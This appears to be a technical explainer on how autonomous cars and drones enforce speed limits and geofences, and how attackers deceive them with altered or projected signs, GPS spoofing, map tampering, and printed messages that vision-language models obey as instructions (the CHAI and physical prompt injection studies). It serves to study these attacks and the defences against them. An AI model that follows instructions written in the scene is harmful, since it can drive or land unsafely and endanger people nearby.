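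A designer can reduce the danger by replacing a hard-to-detect condition with one that is easier to check. If a car cannot recognise black ice, the manufacturer can forbid it to drive below 3 °C. This also keeps the car off many safe roads, just as Waymo's flood restrictions kept its taxis off dry ones. Restricting a car to particular roads and times of day means it will meet fewer unfamiliar conditions, without requiring it to recognise them.

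The operator can also look for missed exits afterwards. Sudden braking, a driver taking over or a disagreement between sensors may show where to look. Aslam and colleagues' approach records such deviations and uses them to improve the system. But some exits leave no such trace because nothing happens to go wrong. To find these, the operator would have to review a random sample of the minutes without an alarm. In the worked example, about one in 20,000 of those minutes is outside the domain, so a reviewer would watch about 330 hours of driving, on average, to find one.

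## Deliberate deception of sensors and positioning

An attacker can make a machine apply the wrong limit by changing what it senses, without breaking into its software. If a car's camera reads a 35 mph sign as 85, or a drone's satellite receiver places it 2 km outside a no-fly zone when it is inside, the machine will break the actual limit even if the rest of the system works perfectly. An attacker may also want the opposite error, such as a falsely low speed limit that makes a car brake on a motorway.

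| Target | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The sign | The surface of a real sign | Physical contact with that sign |
| The camera's view | Something else in view, such as a poster, a projected image or a written message | A surface that the camera will pass |
| Satellite positioning | The radio signals that reach the receiver | A transmitter within range |
| Stored map data | The limit or boundary in the map | The map maker's systems, the update channel, or a way to send in false reports |

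### Early experiments with signs

By 2018, researchers could mislead neural networks with stickers on real traffic signs, but they mostly tested networks from universities. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs.

The best-known demonstration came a year later, in the security company McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Its researchers put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and the Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85. One cruise control feature could set the car's target speed to the detected limit, so the car began to accelerate, and the driver braked well before it reached 85. This seemed to work only with the first version of the feature. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not appear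 vulnerable, although McAfee described its testing of that car as very limited. Fortune (2020) reported that McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists.

Thatcham's proposed filter rejects any value that is not a legal speed limit anywhere in the country. It would not have caught this error, because one toll road in Texas has a limit of 85 mph. A map that listed the street's limit as 35 mph would have caught it.

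Other researchers projected false signs instead of altering real ones. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) describes how a sign projected from a drone triggered a false notification. In a video discussed in Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, the sign is projected onto a building and the device reports that the speed limit has risen from 30 to 90 km/h. The device only informs the driver, so the car did not speed up.

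### Why laboratory attacks often fail on production cars

These demonstrations each used one or two kinds of car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods for hiding a sign from a neural network on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so the team designed the altered signs using public networks and checked whether they also worked on the cars.

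Only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method worked, or about 7%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 52% for attacks moved from one network to another. Both successes were with stop signs and the same car. All 18 combinations with a 25 mph sign failed.

Part of the explanation may be that production cars remember signs. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed throughout the approach, but a false sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of *m* periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in each period with probability *f*. If the periods are independent, then

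P(real sign stays hidden) = *f*ᵐ,

P(false sign registers) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ.

With *f* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the car that missed stop signs had it. The networks in the cars probably also differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to carry over. The tests were small, with three runs per combination, and took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

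The prediction about false signs has held up so far. Some of the same researchers worked on *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which generated images that resemble logos or street art but that a network classifies as traffic signs. The team drove two production cars past these images, ten times for each arrangement, and in 97% of runs the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing.

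Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought the disguised image contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The disguise was still imperfect, because only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. On the road, the team recorded what the cars displayed, not whether they slowed down. In a simulator, a disguised stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

### Written messages and vision-language models

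A vision-language model can also read text in the scene and may treat it as an instruction. *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (2024) was an early study of this weakness in driving.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on three tasks: choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, deciding what a car should do next, and finding a particular police car from the air. They optimised each message on one set of images and tested it on new ones. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

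| Task | GPT-4o, no message | GPT-4o, message | InternVL, no message | InternVL, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving decision | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL often made the wrong driving decision even without a message, so the columns without a message are an important baseline. The team also printed messages and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car that had an obstacle in front of it. GPT-4o's decision was to proceed in about 90% of cases with a message, compared with 4% without one. In one case, its explanation included the risk of a collision but still described moving forward as safe because of the sign.

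The attacker in that study knew the model's instructions. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker who does not know what the user has asked for. On a small ground vehicle, the attacker's messages succeeded in 80–98% of navigation tests, depending on the model. Success rates fell from 81–99% at 1 m to 5–36% at 5 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 5 m in 0.36 seconds, so a message on a road would need much larger letters to take effect in time. The team counted any output containing the target word as a success, which could include a reply that mentioned the message without obeying it.

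Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may be better at ignoring such text, but better reading alone could make the problem worse. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater susceptibility on new images to its better text recognition, and Ling and colleagues suggest that the model they found hardest to mislead was simply worse at reading. They also note that these models are still too slow for most safety-critical control, so the results are more relevant to future vehicles than to cars now on sale.

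One defence compares a written message with the rest of the scene. In a test from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), the words "Safe to land" appeared on a roof full of people. The defended system detected the people, classified the message as misleading and chose another roof. This works when the scene contradicts the message, but a camera may not detect anything that contradicts a false 50 km/h sign on a 30 km/h street.

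### False satellite signals

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. Kassas explains in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeit ones, so the receiver reports a false position while appearing to work normally. Spoofing is more dangerous for a geofence, because a machine that has lost its position can at least warn someone or stop.

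Interference now affects large numbers of ships and aircraft. On 28 February 2026, the day the US and Israel first struck Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in nearby waters, and some ships' systems showed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). A week later, the number of ships affected each day had passed 1,650 (Shukla, 2026, *GPS Jamming Explained*). In civil aviation, UN estimates show that spoofing rose by 500% between January and August 2024, and pilots had to fall back on other instruments (cited in Gaur, *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*).

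Deliberate deception is often aimed at drones. Antena 3's *Bruiaj masiv al GPS-ului de-a lungul întregului Flanc Estic al NATO* (2026) explains that false signals from Russia's Kaliningrad region can make Ukrainian attack drones miscalculate their position and stray towards the Baltic states and Finland. Those countries' borders are in effect limits that the drones cross because their position estimates are wrong.

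In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after its displayed position jumped far from its true one, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*. The case closest to a defeated geofence is unproven. Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* quotes the head of the Royal Institute of Navigation on speculation that Iran has used false signals to make ships appear outside its waters when they had already entered them.

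A drone's geofence can fail in the same way, even if the stored boundary is correct. The opposite error is also possible, because a drone with an enforced geofence would be blocked from taking off from a field where flying is legal if it received one of the false airport positions. The protection level, the calculated bound on position error, may not reveal the problem, because counterfeit signals that agree with one another can produce a small bound even when the error is many kilometres.

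False positions can also spread. Ships broadcast their positions to avoid collisions, so a ship with a false position misleads nearby ships. Drones broadcast theirs too, so a drone with a false position may mislead authorities trying to trace it.

Cars are less vulnerable to spoofing when they can match their surroundings to a map, but an error of 20 m can be enough to move a car from a motorway to its service road on the map. Producing that exact error in a moving car is harder than disrupting every receiver in an area. Criminals as well as militaries have used spoofing. Kassas mentions a highway robbery in which thieves used it to steal tequila worth a million dollars.

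### Tampering with the map

An attacker who changed the limit in a map would not have to go near the road. The change could reach every car that downloads the map, and each car would apply the wrong limit even if its position was accurate. There is much less public evidence of this than of altered signs or false satellite signals, probably because map makers can protect a few servers more easily than a road authority can guard thousands of signs.

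An attacker can also corrupt a map that learns from its users by sending false reports, without breaking in. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart with 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed heavy traffic on nearly empty streets. The phones affected traffic data, not a legal limit, but a server that changes a limit after five matching reports must verify that they came from five real cars.

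### What each defence relies on

One approach is to make the sign-reading network harder to mislead. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a training method on photographs of an altered 35 mph sign. Four networks read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases with the method and in 6 without it. The evaluation did not include attacks designed against the defended networks, so an attacker who adapted to the defence might succeed more often.

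Filtering suspicious images can do more harm than good. Ma and colleagues found that one filter reduced their attack's success rate to 44%, but the network then detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another filter preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

The other defences don't depend on making the network itself more robust.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
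|---|---|---|
| Agreement between independent sources | An altered sign that the map contradicts, or a false position that the surroundings contradict | Limits that only one source can supply, and attacks on both sources |
| Plausibility checks over time | Sudden jumps in position, impossible limits, signs that appear only for a moment | Gradual position errors and believable false signs |
| Authenticated satellite signals | Invented satellite data | Jamming, rebroadcast genuine signals, and every attack on signs or maps |
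| Signed map data | Changes made after the map maker signed the data | False reports accepted before signing, out-of-date maps and false positions |

The benefit of checking the map against the camera depends on how the car resolves a conflict between them. If it obeys the lower of the two speed limits, an attacker has to deceive both to make it speed but only one to make it brake, and Ma's 5 km/h image would be enough for that. The earlier error calculations don't apply here because they treated failures as chance events, and an attacker can deliberately cause two at once.

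Independent sources of position include cameras, radar, inertial sensors and other radio signals. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency now advises crews to practise radar, visual and celestial navigation, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. A drone over open water has fewer options than a car in a city, since there may be no landmarks in its camera's view.

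Requiring a car to detect a sign repeatedly before accepting it makes signs harder to fake but easier to hide. If the car in the five-period example accepts a sign only when it detects it in at least three periods, the chance that a false sign registers falls from 97% to 50%, but the chance that a real one stays hidden rises from 3% to 50%. A car can check its position by comparing satellite data with the distance measured from its wheel rotations. If the wheel measurement is accurate to 1%, the car will notice a sudden jump of 500 m but not an error that grows to 40 m over 5 km.

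Europe's Galileo satellites have offered authenticated navigation data since July 2025, so a suitable receiver can check that the data came from the system. This does not prove that the signal came straight from the satellite, because someone can record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it later. A digital signature on a map similarly proves who issued the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the limit is right. An old map's signature also remains valid, so a car may accept outdated limits unless it checks the map's date.

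### Which method is easier to deceive at scale?

Perception-based enforcement is easier to deceive at a single location. Anyone who can reach a sign or put up a poster can try, and an image that works on one car will probably work on others with the same software. But the image only affects cars that pass it, so affecting a hundred streets takes about a hundred copies, and someone may notice and remove any of them.

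Map-based enforcement is easier to deceive at scale, because many machines share the same satellite signals and stored data. Interference in the Gulf affected more than a thousand ships in a day, and a false map entry could reach a whole fleet without any roadside equipment. However, the access needed to alter a map is harder to get, especially if the map is digitally signed. Crude interference also tends to produce implausible positions, which a car in a city can reject by checking its surroundings. A drone that relies on satellites alone to stay outside a boundary is the most exposed, because almost any false position on the permitted side will let it cross.
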